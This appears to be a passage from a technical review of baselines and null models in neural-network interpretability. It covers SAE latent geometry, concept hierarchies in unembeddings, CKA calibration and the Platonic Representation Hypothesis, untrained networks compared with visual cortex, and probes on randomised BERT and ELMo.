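These tests firmly reject the idea that latents active in the same texts point in unrelated directions. They don't measure how strong the match is, because shuffles of 16,000 labels vary so little that even a weak match can be many standard deviations from chance. With three lobes of equal size, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an agreement score of only about 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match.

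Neither null preserves how often each latent is active, so frequency could explain part of the match. A latent active in 1% of blocks and one active in 50% can't have a φ above 0.10, whereas two latents that are both active in 1% can reach 1. Clustering by φ therefore tends to group latents of similar frequency. Li, Michaud and colleagues found that direction also varies with frequency in a related SAE, where latents at one end of the frequency ranking pointed more along the main directions of variation in the activations. Shuffling the labels only among latents of similar frequency would remove this effect. Some of the match would probably remain, since the division between code and English doesn't seem to be only a difference in frequency.

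Shared tokens are a more serious worry, because two latents that respond to the same token are always active in the same block. Both also help to rebuild the same activation vector, so their directions may well be similar. A stricter count would include only pairs that are active in the same block but on different tokens. One result suggests that shared tokens aren't the full explanation. Latents with similar directions had higher φ values in both layers examined, but the effect was weaker in layer 0, even though latents in early layers often stand for single tokens.

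The lobe test still seems to lack both controls, though later studies have used similar ones for other questions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares one quarter of an SAE's latents with others matched for frequency. The matching cut the standardised difference in frequency from 0.72 to 0.08, and the accuracy gap under study grew from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points. The paper warns that its control does not match the kind of feature, so the problem of shared tokens remains. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, builds its null from 1,000 latents drawn at random from the same SAE instead of from Gaussian directions. This null keeps the overall shape of the SAE's directions but does not match their frequency.

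Whether lobes are surprising also depends on what one expected. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 forum post, describes two versions of the default view. In the first, any nearly orthogonal arrangement of features is good enough, and in the second, the correlations between features determine all the structure that matters. Random Gaussian directions are a fair null for the first version, so the lobes are evidence against it, whereas the second version predicts something like lobes.

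Li, Michaud and colleagues also compared the whole cloud of directions with an isotropic Gaussian. The real cloud's variance is spread far less evenly across dimensions. But the activations are also uneven, though less so, and an SAE fitted to them could hardly produce an even cloud. To test for clustering, they used a better null, a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real cloud. They compared the Gaussian's theoretical entropy with the real cloud's entropy, which they estimated from distances between neighbouring points. Such estimates are biased in 100 dimensions, so it would be safer to draw random points from the Gaussian and estimate their entropy in the same way.

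### Concept hierarchies at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made a more precise claim. They studied unembedding vectors, one per token, which a language model compares with its final activation to score possible next tokens. They first whitened the vectors, which means centring and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. Then they estimated a vector ℓ for each concept from its tokens. Their theory predicts that

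ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

The reasoning is that turning a bird into a fish should change the kind of animal but not whether it is an animal. The theory also places the categories of a concept at the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. It was tested on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged this in a December 2024 forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated members, and got the same right angles and simplices. They also got them using real animal categories with random unembedding vectors. The abstract of the ICLR version calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

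High dimension can't be the whole reason, because c − p is not at right angles to p when the two are random. A small example shows what is. Take six token vectors a to f, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Let an invented parent concept contain a, b and c, let its child contain only a, and represent each concept by the average of its tokens. Then

parent · (child − parent) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

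The right angle is exact, and it arises because the child's token is also in the parent's average. If the parent contained d, e and f instead, the cosine would be −0.5. (The post's version of this example adds the tokens instead of averaging them, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 and breaks the relation.)

One of the original authors made much the same distinction in a comment on an earlier version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The author conceded that the first experiments lacked baselines, and described new ones.

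| Token vectors | Parent and child | Right angle? |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Parent chosen at random | No |
| Shuffled among tokens | Child's tokens included in the parent's | Yes |
| Shuffled among tokens | Data split to disrupt the inclusion | No |
| Real | Data split to disrupt the inclusion | Yes |

The nonsense categories exposed a flaw, since inclusion alone produces the right angle. But some of the effect remains after splitting the data. A simple explanation would be that animal words share a component, and subtracting the parent from the child removes it, leaving a vector mostly unrelated to the parent.

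The comment also disputed the post's finding that the vectors for joy and sadness, which are opposites, are at right angles. The plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector for joy, the cosine between the two emotions was 0.22, which is positive and ten times the typical value for random vectors.

The simplices are weaker evidence than the right angles, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. The theory also predicts that a category's tokens gather at its corner, but according to the comment they are somewhat dispersed in practice. Another commenter drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Distance from the centre, unlike shape, might therefore distinguish real categories from random ones.

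All of this concerns single tokens at the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to the middle layers and to multi-token names such as Babe Ruth.

### Geometry inherited from word statistics

The next question is where the remaining structure comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's tree tend to appear near each other in text. They measured how far each pair of words co-occurs beyond what the words' separate frequencies imply, and found that the average falls roughly exponentially with distance in the tree:

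f(distance) = α e^(−β × distance)

For a small tree of organisms, the fitted β was 1.235, so each extra step cuts the score by about 70%.

This is enough to predict a geometry for word2vec, an older method whose word vectors come almost directly from co-occurrence. In a balanced tree, swapping the bird and fish branches leaves all distances unchanged. A main direction of variation can therefore have the same values on both branches or values with opposite signs. Nava and Wyart proved that the opposite-sign directions appear in order from coarse to fine, first separating plants from animals and then birds from fish. They sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted main directions with the real ones. Word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B both matched the predictions far better than versions with the words shuffled.

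They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied the right-angle test. The cosines were close to zero, as in Gemma, whereas random parents gave values far from zero. This comparison can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of shared words. Each concept vector used an independently chosen 70% of the concept's words, so parent and child still shared many words, and random parents remove both that overlap and the relation in meaning. The coarse-to-fine pattern is better evidence because it compares individual words, which don't overlap.

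Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their results support only the weaker claim that word statistics are sufficient to produce this organisation. Their proof covers word2vec, and they leave the training of transformers as an open problem.

The co-occurrence model shows that a real hierarchy in the vectors can come from a real pattern in the text, unlike the nonsense categories, for which a test can report a hierarchy where there is none. A network that has picked up this pattern has learned something that an untrained network would lack. Showing that the network has a special mechanism for hierarchies, or that it uses the right angles when it reasons about animals, would require intervening on the vectors. Nava and Wyart cite similar derivations for parallelograms, from attributes such as gender, and for circles and maps, from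 attributes such as season and location. The same explanation may well apply to the SAE lobes, since they are by definition groups of latents that occur together.

### An audit of 141 hypotheses

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives an idea of how many geometric claims fail against harder baselines. An AI agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about gene vectors, mainly those of scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Many of the hypotheses were about whether the geometry of these vectors reveals which genes regulate which.

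About 70 hypotheses clearly failed, 30 were inconclusive and 40 had results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 of the 40 beat the first null chosen for them, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test.

That test takes the 95th percentile of every null in the study and uses the highest as the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a score is 0.05 and the 95th percentiles are 0.01 for shuffled vectors, 0.03 for shuffled labels and 0.06 for gene pairs matched on how strongly their activity correlates. The score would pass a test against either of the first two nulls but fail the strict test. Researchers therefore can't choose a lenient null, and a finding has to score higher than each of the listed explanations would usually produce. The test doesn't combine those explanations, so two confounding factors acting together could still produce a passing score. It also doesn't correct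 for testing 141 hypotheses, about seven of which would pass a single 5% test by luck. Kendiukhov's requirement that results hold across tissues and data splits makes such luck rarer.

In the strict comparison that was broken down by tissue, only immune tissue had a positive average margin (+0.012). The two lung datasets had average margins of −0.008 and −0.023.

Large effects were no more likely than small ones to pass stricter controls. One measure of curvature improved the prediction of regulatory pairs in all 24 tests, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.079 on average, yet it failed the stricter controls in every data split. A different measure added only 0.026 and passed. The strongest measure that passed added 0.094, but it used known regulatory annotations as an input, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the model's geometry.

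The matched gene pairs play the same role here as co-occurrence does for words. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors whether or not one regulates the other. When Kendiukhov controlled for this shared activity, the advantage of one distance measure fell from 0.017 to 0.008 and was no longer statistically significant in two of the three datasets.

A strict null can also hide real structure by producing too much structure of its own. The audit looked for loops with persistent homology, which links points closer than some distance, gradually raises the distance, and records how long each loop lasts before triangles fill it in. scGPT's vectors had more loop structure than shuffled vectors in at least 11 of the 12 layers in every dataset. But when the audit compared the vectors' nearest-neighbour graph with random rewirings that kept each point's number of links,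 none of 24 tests was significant. Rewiring replaces links between neighbours with links across the whole graph, which breaks up triangles and may leave many loops open. Having no more loop structure than such graphs is therefore weak evidence that the real loops are accidental, yet under the strict rule one null of this kind could rule out every finding about loops.

### Untrained networks that disagree

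All these baselines are ensembles, but researchers sometimes compare a trained network with a single untrained copy. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. The networks it studies have two inputs and seven or eight hidden neurons, and they classify points by quadrant of the plane. Bleher describes each network by a directed simplicial complex, a graph whose links can join more than two neurons. A group of neurons is linked to another neuron if suppressing the whole group changes that neuron's activity. Each neuron, link or larger group counts as one simplex.

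Networks designed by hand for the task had at most 23 simplices, while trained ones had up to 365, which looks like a sign of rich learned structure. Bleher then built complexes for three untrained networks of each design, using the same inputs. The table gives the number of simplices for the design with eight hidden neurons.

| Inputs from | Trained | Untrained, seed 0 | Untrained, seed 1 | Untrained, seed 2 |
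|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrant 1 | 24 | 48 | 100 | 10 |
| Quadrant 2 | 220 | 370 | 419 | 8 |
| Quadrant 3 | 132 | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| Quadrant 4 | 38 | 10 | 27 | 58 |

In quadrant 2, a researcher who used seed 2 as the baseline would conclude that training had increased the structure 27-fold, because the untrained network with that seed has only its eight neurons and no links. With seed 1, they would conclude that training had halved it. Five of the 12 untrained complexes are larger than the trained one for the same quadrant. In the other design, all 12 are smaller, but one has 327 simplices compared with 346 in the trained complex, while the other two seeds have 10 and 11 on the same inputs.

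Results from three seeds vary widely, but a p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 untrained networks. More trained networks are needed too, because Bleher trained only one of each design.

Part of the spread comes from how the complexes grow. The method tests a larger group only if it has accepted all the smaller groups inside it, so one missing link can remove many simplices. In the trained networks, a correction for multiple testing rejected 21 candidates, which kept 206 others from being tested. Counting only the links between pairs of neurons would probably give steadier numbers. Larger networks may also vary less from seed to seed, but finding out requires training or initialising several of them.

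## Similarity between networks, and between networks and brains

Some claims about structure are that two systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain, represent the same inputs in similar ways. The usual baseline is a permutation null, which shuffles the pairing between the two systems' inputs. For comparisons with brains, researchers often add an untrained network as a second baseline. Later work has overturned or disputed conclusions based on each baseline.

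### Two measures of similarity

Suppose two networks process the same n inputs. A layer of the first gives a table X and a layer of the second gives a table Y, each with n rows, but X has d_x columns and Y has d_y. The layers may differ in width, and no unit in one has an obvious counterpart in the other, so researchers compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does this with inner products. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

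CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the pairs of inputs with large inner products in one network also have large ones in the other. Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the order of distances. For each input, it finds the k closest inputs in each network and computes the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

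In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their training data and objectives differ, or one learns from images and another from text. As evidence, they gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

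### Wide layers look alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with the width of the layers even when the layers have nothing in common. Take two layers with independent random activations, where every unit has mean 0 and variance 1. The measured covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other averages 0, but its square averages 1/(n − 1), because any finite sample contains some accidental covariance. There are d_x d_y such pairs of units. If C is the matrix of their covariances, then

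E‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

To turn this into a CKA score, let both layers have width d, and skip the centring, since the true means are zero. The numerator is then about d²/n. Each layer's own covariance matrix has d diagonal entries close to 1 and about d² other entries whose squares average 1/n, so its squared size is d + d²/n. The denominator is the product of two such sizes, which is again d + d²/n. Therefore

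CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units per layer, two unrelated layers score about 0.5. With 4,000 units, they score 0.8. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 inputs and models with between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input. Over that range, the formula gives scores from 0.16 to 0.89.

Real activations have lower baselines than this because a few directions carry much of their variance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average score for shuffled pairings, which is the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensions divided by n − 1. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. Two layers with 50 effective dimensions each would average about 0.05 on 1,024 shuffled inputs, however many units they had. Extra width therefore raises the baseline only if the network spreads its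 activity across more directions. This apparently happens in two families of vision models, where Gröger and colleagues found that the score needed to beat chance on the same 1,024 images rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

Neighbour overlap has no such problem. Two random sets of k inputs, drawn from the n − 1 available, have k²/(n − 1) members in common on average, so the expected overlap is

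k / (n − 1)

For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01 at any width.

### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with L_A and L_B layers give M = L_A × L_B chances of an accidental match. If the chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, and large values are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected best score is at most

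μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. This grows slowly. The best of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which makes the effective number of draws smaller than M.

Searching for the most similar pair of layers is more misleading when the layers have different baselines, because the search favours the pairs with the highest baselines. Larger models tend to be both deeper, which gives the search more pairs to choose from, and wider, which raises their baselines.

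### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

To correct for width, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image goes with a random caption, and recompute the score. The shuffle keeps each layer's width and effective dimension. They repeat the shuffle K times and put the real score and the shuffled ones in order. The cutoff τ is the value that only 5% of this list exceeds. The calibrated score is

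s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a cutoff of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and anything at or below the cutoff becomes 0.

Because the search over layers selects the highest score, its null distribution should also consist of highest scores. In each round, Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all the layers of a model, compute the score for every pair of layers and keep only the highest. They then compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers first and taking the maximum afterwards isn't enough, because in their simulations with unrelated artificial networks, scores calibrated this way still rose with the number of layers.

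They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (match after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
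| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears but local neighbourhoods stay aligned. They propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

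The trend disappeared, but all 204 pairs remained significantly similar on both global and local measures. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it is not negligible.

The correlation for unbiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01, which is puzzling because this version of the measure already subtracts the accidental similarity. Shi and colleagues prove that with shuffled pairings its average is exactly zero and its typical size is about 1.4/n, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Even the largest of a few thousand such values should be only around 0.01. Subtracting so little should hardly affect a trend unless the models' scores differ by similarly small amounts.

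The claim that local distances don't align rests mostly on another version of CKA, which gives each pair of inputs a weight of exp(−distance²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, only very close pairs count. Raw scores were near 1, calibrated scores were about 0, and scores for most pairs of models did not differ significantly from chance. I don't think this test could have detected much alignment. Two inputs at a distance of 0.5 get a weight of about 0.000004, so unless many inputs lie very close together, each one is similar only to itself in both networks. The raw score is then close to 1 whatever the networks have learned, which leaves little signal after calibration. With σ = 0.5, alignment was significant, although it stopped rising among the largest models.

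### What shuffled pairs leave out

The permutation test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in clusters, such as several photographs of the same building, the shuffles have to preserve the clusters, for instance by moving inputs only within them.

A more important limit is that the null represents no relationship at all, while two networks that process the same images are related through those images even if neither has learned anything. Suppose the inputs have p independent dimensions and two unrelated random linear maps send them to d units each. By the same algebra as before, with p in place of n, the CKA between the two outputs is about d/(p + d), no matter how many inputs we use. With 100 input dimensions and 900 units, it is 0.9. It is this high because a random map onto many units roughly preserves the inner products of its inputs, so both outputs have roughly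 the same geometry. With enough inputs, shuffling the pairs would bring the CKA close to zero, so the calibrated score would also be about 0.9.

Gröger and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving unrelated random networks the same Gaussian noise. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero, and they conclude that calibration removes the false similarity regardless of how the activations arise. The formula suggests this can't hold in general. Their result would make sense if the noise had many more dimensions than the networks had units. Natural images are different, because a few properties, such as overall brightness, account for much of their variation.

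An image and its caption share less information than two copies of the same image, but even an untrained vision model and an untrained language model might agree on some neighbours, because captions that mention snow tend to go with white pictures. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the level of a calibrated score. Conclusions drawn from the trend with capability are safer, because every model receives the same images or captions. But larger untrained models might preserve more of their input than smaller ones, and running the analysis on untrained models of each size would measure that.

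### Whether global convergence survives

Several groups have disputed the Aristotelian reading. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this reading relies on comparing two measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores the size of distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, the n − 1 links that connect all the inputs with the least total distance, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. After the same calibration, this overlap generally rose with model capacity, as neighbour overlap did.

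They then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as the two networks disagree about its length:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network, and τ here sets the tolerance. As the tolerance shrank, the scores fell and the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations at every scale and much less on distances. The results at the strictest settings should be treated as weak evidence, though. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. Almost any two networks would score close to zero at that setting, so the scores can't show much of a trend.

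The spanning tree also captures less global structure than it appears to, because most of the links that models' trees share join an input to its nearest neighbour. The tree must include every input's nearest-neighbour link, since that is the shortest way to connect the input to the rest. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared tree links in the vision and language models they studied. The remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would produce, but showed no established trend with model size.

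Their main objection to Gröger and colleagues is that the shuffled maxima used as the null tend to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, while the real best match may occur in other layers. If a small model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a cutoff of 0.10, and a large model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a cutoff of 0.30, the calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29. The small model now scores higher, even if the large model's best match comes from a layer whose own baseline is low. The test is still valid for checking whether any similarity exists, but the calibrated scores are hard to compare across models.

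In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of each model alone. The family has only four sizes, so neither number is precise. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right to me because the evidence against it depends heavily on a search over layers that the hypothesis doesn't require.

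They also offer a reason why networks might match on neighbours but not on distances. In a simplified mathematical model, two networks learn by matching related inputs, each with a different training objective. Both networks end up with all distances in the same order, but one network's distances are a nonlinear function of the other's. Neighbour overlap is then perfect while CKA stays below 1, so a low CKA doesn't always mean that the networks differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

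Overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the comparison to a million Wikipedia pairs and 15 million pairs from another collection. With so many candidates, an input's nearest neighbours were closer in both the image model and the language model, but the overlap between the two sets of neighbours collapsed at a fixed k. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, because the ten nearest inputs among a million are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, overlap stayed nearly stable. The chance level also falls, from about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs to 0.00001 with a million, so an overlap of 0.01 is at chance in the smaller set but a thousand times chance in the larger one.

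### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use a similar method, representational similarity analysis, to compare networks with brains. For every pair of images, they compute how different the brain's activity patterns for the two images are, usually as one minus the correlation between the patterns. They do the same for the network. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. The baseline is again an untrained network.

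Leutenegger (2026) reported in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* that this baseline, an untrained network, beat a trained one. The comparison used 720 photographs of objects and brain scans of three people from the THINGS dataset. A small untrained convolutional network scored 0.053 in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex first processes visual input, and the trained version scored 0.022. Predicting one participant's brain responses from the other two participants' scored 0.051, so the untrained network seemed to do as well as the data allowed. Leutenegger concluded that architecture matters more than learning at this stage of vision.

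The trained network had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the test images were 224 pixels wide. Four months later, a follow-up, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), varied the size of the test images. The untrained network's lead grew steadily from −0.001 at 32 pixels to +0.030 at 224. Photographs shrunk to 32 pixels and enlarged again still gave a lead of +0.035, so fine detail was not the cause. None of the four explanations tested accounted for the effect. The average brightness of each image alone scored 0.054, which makes the untrained network's 0.053 much less impressive.

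In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the lead to how the analysis had normalised the brain data. Some voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures, respond strongly to every image, so all the brain's patterns share a common profile, which raises the correlation between any two of them. Suppose each pattern combines this profile with a part specific to the image, and the specific parts are unrelated. Two patterns then correlate at 0.9 if the profile is three times as strong as the specific part in both, and at 0.5 if the two parts are equally strong. As a result, the list of differences mainly reflects how strongly the brain responded to each image.

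The original analysis standardised each voxel over all twelve scanning sessions. But each person saw all 720 photographs in a single session, so that session's average profile remained in the data. The table gives the untrained network's lead under three conventions. NSD is a second dataset, with eight people and 515 images of natural scenes.

| Normalisation of each voxel | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
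| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

NSD spread its image presentations over 30 sessions, so standardising over all of them left no common profile. Before downloading the unnormalised NSD data, Leutenegger recorded a prediction that they would show the lead, and they did in all eight participants. This is strong evidence that the convention can create the effect.

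The common profile helps the untrained network because a shared profile also dominates that network's own patterns, more than it does the trained network's. Both networks predicted the strength of the brain's response to each image about equally well. When Leutenegger removed the influence of response strength from both lists of differences, the lead in the unnormalised NSD data fell from +0.116 to −0.009. That correction assumes that strengths add up across the two images in a pair, a form Leutenegger chose after simulations on artificial data. A correction based on the difference in strength reduced the lead only to +0.048.

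Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, gave the opposite ranking when used to predict each voxel's response from the network's activations. The trained network scored higher on average in THINGS and for all eight people in NSD. A common profile can't affect this method because it only adds a constant to each voxel's response, which the regression fits separately.

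Some of the original effect remains unexplained. With Euclidean distance in place of correlation, the untrained network still led by 0.023 in THINGS under every normalisation, though not in NSD. Neither network modelled V1 well. In NSD, a regression on local brightness and contrast predicted the voxels better than either network, with a typical correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

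### Settings of the baseline

The score of an untrained baseline network depends on choices that have nothing to do with learning. Leutenegger combined several ways of normalising the units and voxels and of measuring distance, which gave 28 distinct analyses of V1. In THINGS, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive, so a researcher who ran only one of them could have reported any of these three results. In NSD with its standard normalisation, none favoured the untrained network and 13 favoured the trained one.

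Batch normalisation uses running averages that a network normally collects during training. In an untrained network, these averages can either be left at their initial values or be collected by passing images through the network without changing its weights. In one THINGS participant, these two untrained versions differed by 0.047, more than the 0.028 between the version with initial values and the trained network. With ridge regression, the two untrained versions differed by only 0.002. In the August study, the untrained network had kept most of its lead when the averages were collected at the resolution of the test images, so studies should also report which images they used for this step.

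Whether training seems to add anything also depends on the test given to the trained and untrained networks. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an untrained image classifier with one trained on photographs. In the layer it examined, 7.7% of the untrained network's units responded selectively to particular numbers of dots, compared with 5.7% in the trained network. A simple classifier using that layer's responses identified which of two pictures had more dots 84.5% of the time without training and 85.4% with it. The difference was larger when the task was to identify the picture with the larger proportion of white dots, using pairs in which the other picture had more white dots in total. The untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained one scored 60.6%.

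## Probes and circuits found in random networks

The simple classifier in the number-sense experiment was a probe. If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label that the probe can extract, but the network may never use that information. Claims about circuits are stronger, because a circuit is a subgraph of the network that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers test these claims by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. Both methods can produce convincing results on networks with random weights, though for different reasons.

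### The salmon and the random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with a demonstration on a copy of BERT in which every weight is random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some neurons' activity correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe trained on the activations predicted sentiment more accurately than chance.

The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were more active during the photographs at a threshold of p < 0.001, which about eight would pass by chance. After they applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxels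 were significant, even at a threshold of 0.25. *Go Figure*, an article on brain images, criticizes the frequent use of the salmon as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, since the corrected analysis gave the right answer.

The same correction applies to the correlations in the random BERT. A layer of the standard BERT has 768 neurons, so about 38 would reach p < 0.05 by chance. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to reach that threshold. Dividing the threshold by the number of neurons raises the required correlation to about 0.23, which few accidental correlations would reach.

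The probe's accuracy holds up after correcting for the number of tests because it comes from a single test. The dead salmon's brain could not respond to the photographs, but a BERT with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn to tell "awful" from "wonderful". A few of the single-neuron correlations may be real for the same reason. Correcting for the number of tests does not prevent the mistake of concluding that BERT had learned about sentiment.

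In a full article under the same title, Bennett and colleagues point out another error that the correction does not fix. If researchers select the voxels with the highest correlations and then report their average correlation on the same data, the average will be too high. For the same reason, researchers who choose neurons or circuits for their scores need fresh data to evaluate them.

Comparing probes on trained and randomised networks addresses that mistake. The comparison found no clear difference between sentiment probes on trained BERT and those on randomised copies, but the appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports clearer differences for two other kinds of probe.

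| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better, by a much smaller margin |
| Location of named places, Pythia-160M | Even the word embeddings do better | The final layers do better, with a z-score of about 25 |

The test therefore rules out only some of the findings. In the last row, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so the comparison measures only what the later layers add. Any geographic information in those embeddings is part of the baseline.

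### Random labels for trained networks

A probe also learns, so it may succeed by memorising. If a probe can identify each word from the activations, it could store the word's usual part of speech and score well even if the network represents no grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorise in this way.

For tagging parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. Each word keeps its tag wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The only way to learn this control task is to identify each word and memorise its tag, which also means that nobody can do better than chance on words missing from the training text. They defined a probe's selectivity as

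selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly. It scored 71.2% on the control task, which uses random tags, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3% of words correctly but scored 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was therefore only 4.5, and the extra 0.1 points of accuracy could easily come from memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

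Hewitt and Liang also used an untrained network, which received ELMo's trained word embeddings and mixed them with random weights. These are the linear probe's results:

| Activations from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Comparing a probe's accuracy with an untrained baseline can hide what training changed, because two probes may reach the same accuracy in different ways. A probe tags parts of speech only 0.3 points more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network, but it is ten points less accurate at memorising random tags from that layer, probably because the identity of each word is harder to read there. Since it tags real parts of speech just as well, it must depend less on recognising individual words.

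Random labels have the opposite limitation. They show how much a probe could memorise from a trained network's activations, but not whether the information a selective probe detects was already present before training. The untrained network's selectivity of 20.6 is well above zero, although part of that may come from the trained embeddings it received.

Selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe, because control accuracy depends on both. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested three kinds of probe on random tags, and all of them did much worse when the language model was random. By selectivity, the paper's own prompting method would have ranked last of the three, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. In ELMo, however, random tags were easier to learn from the untrained network, perhaps because it kept the trained embeddings.

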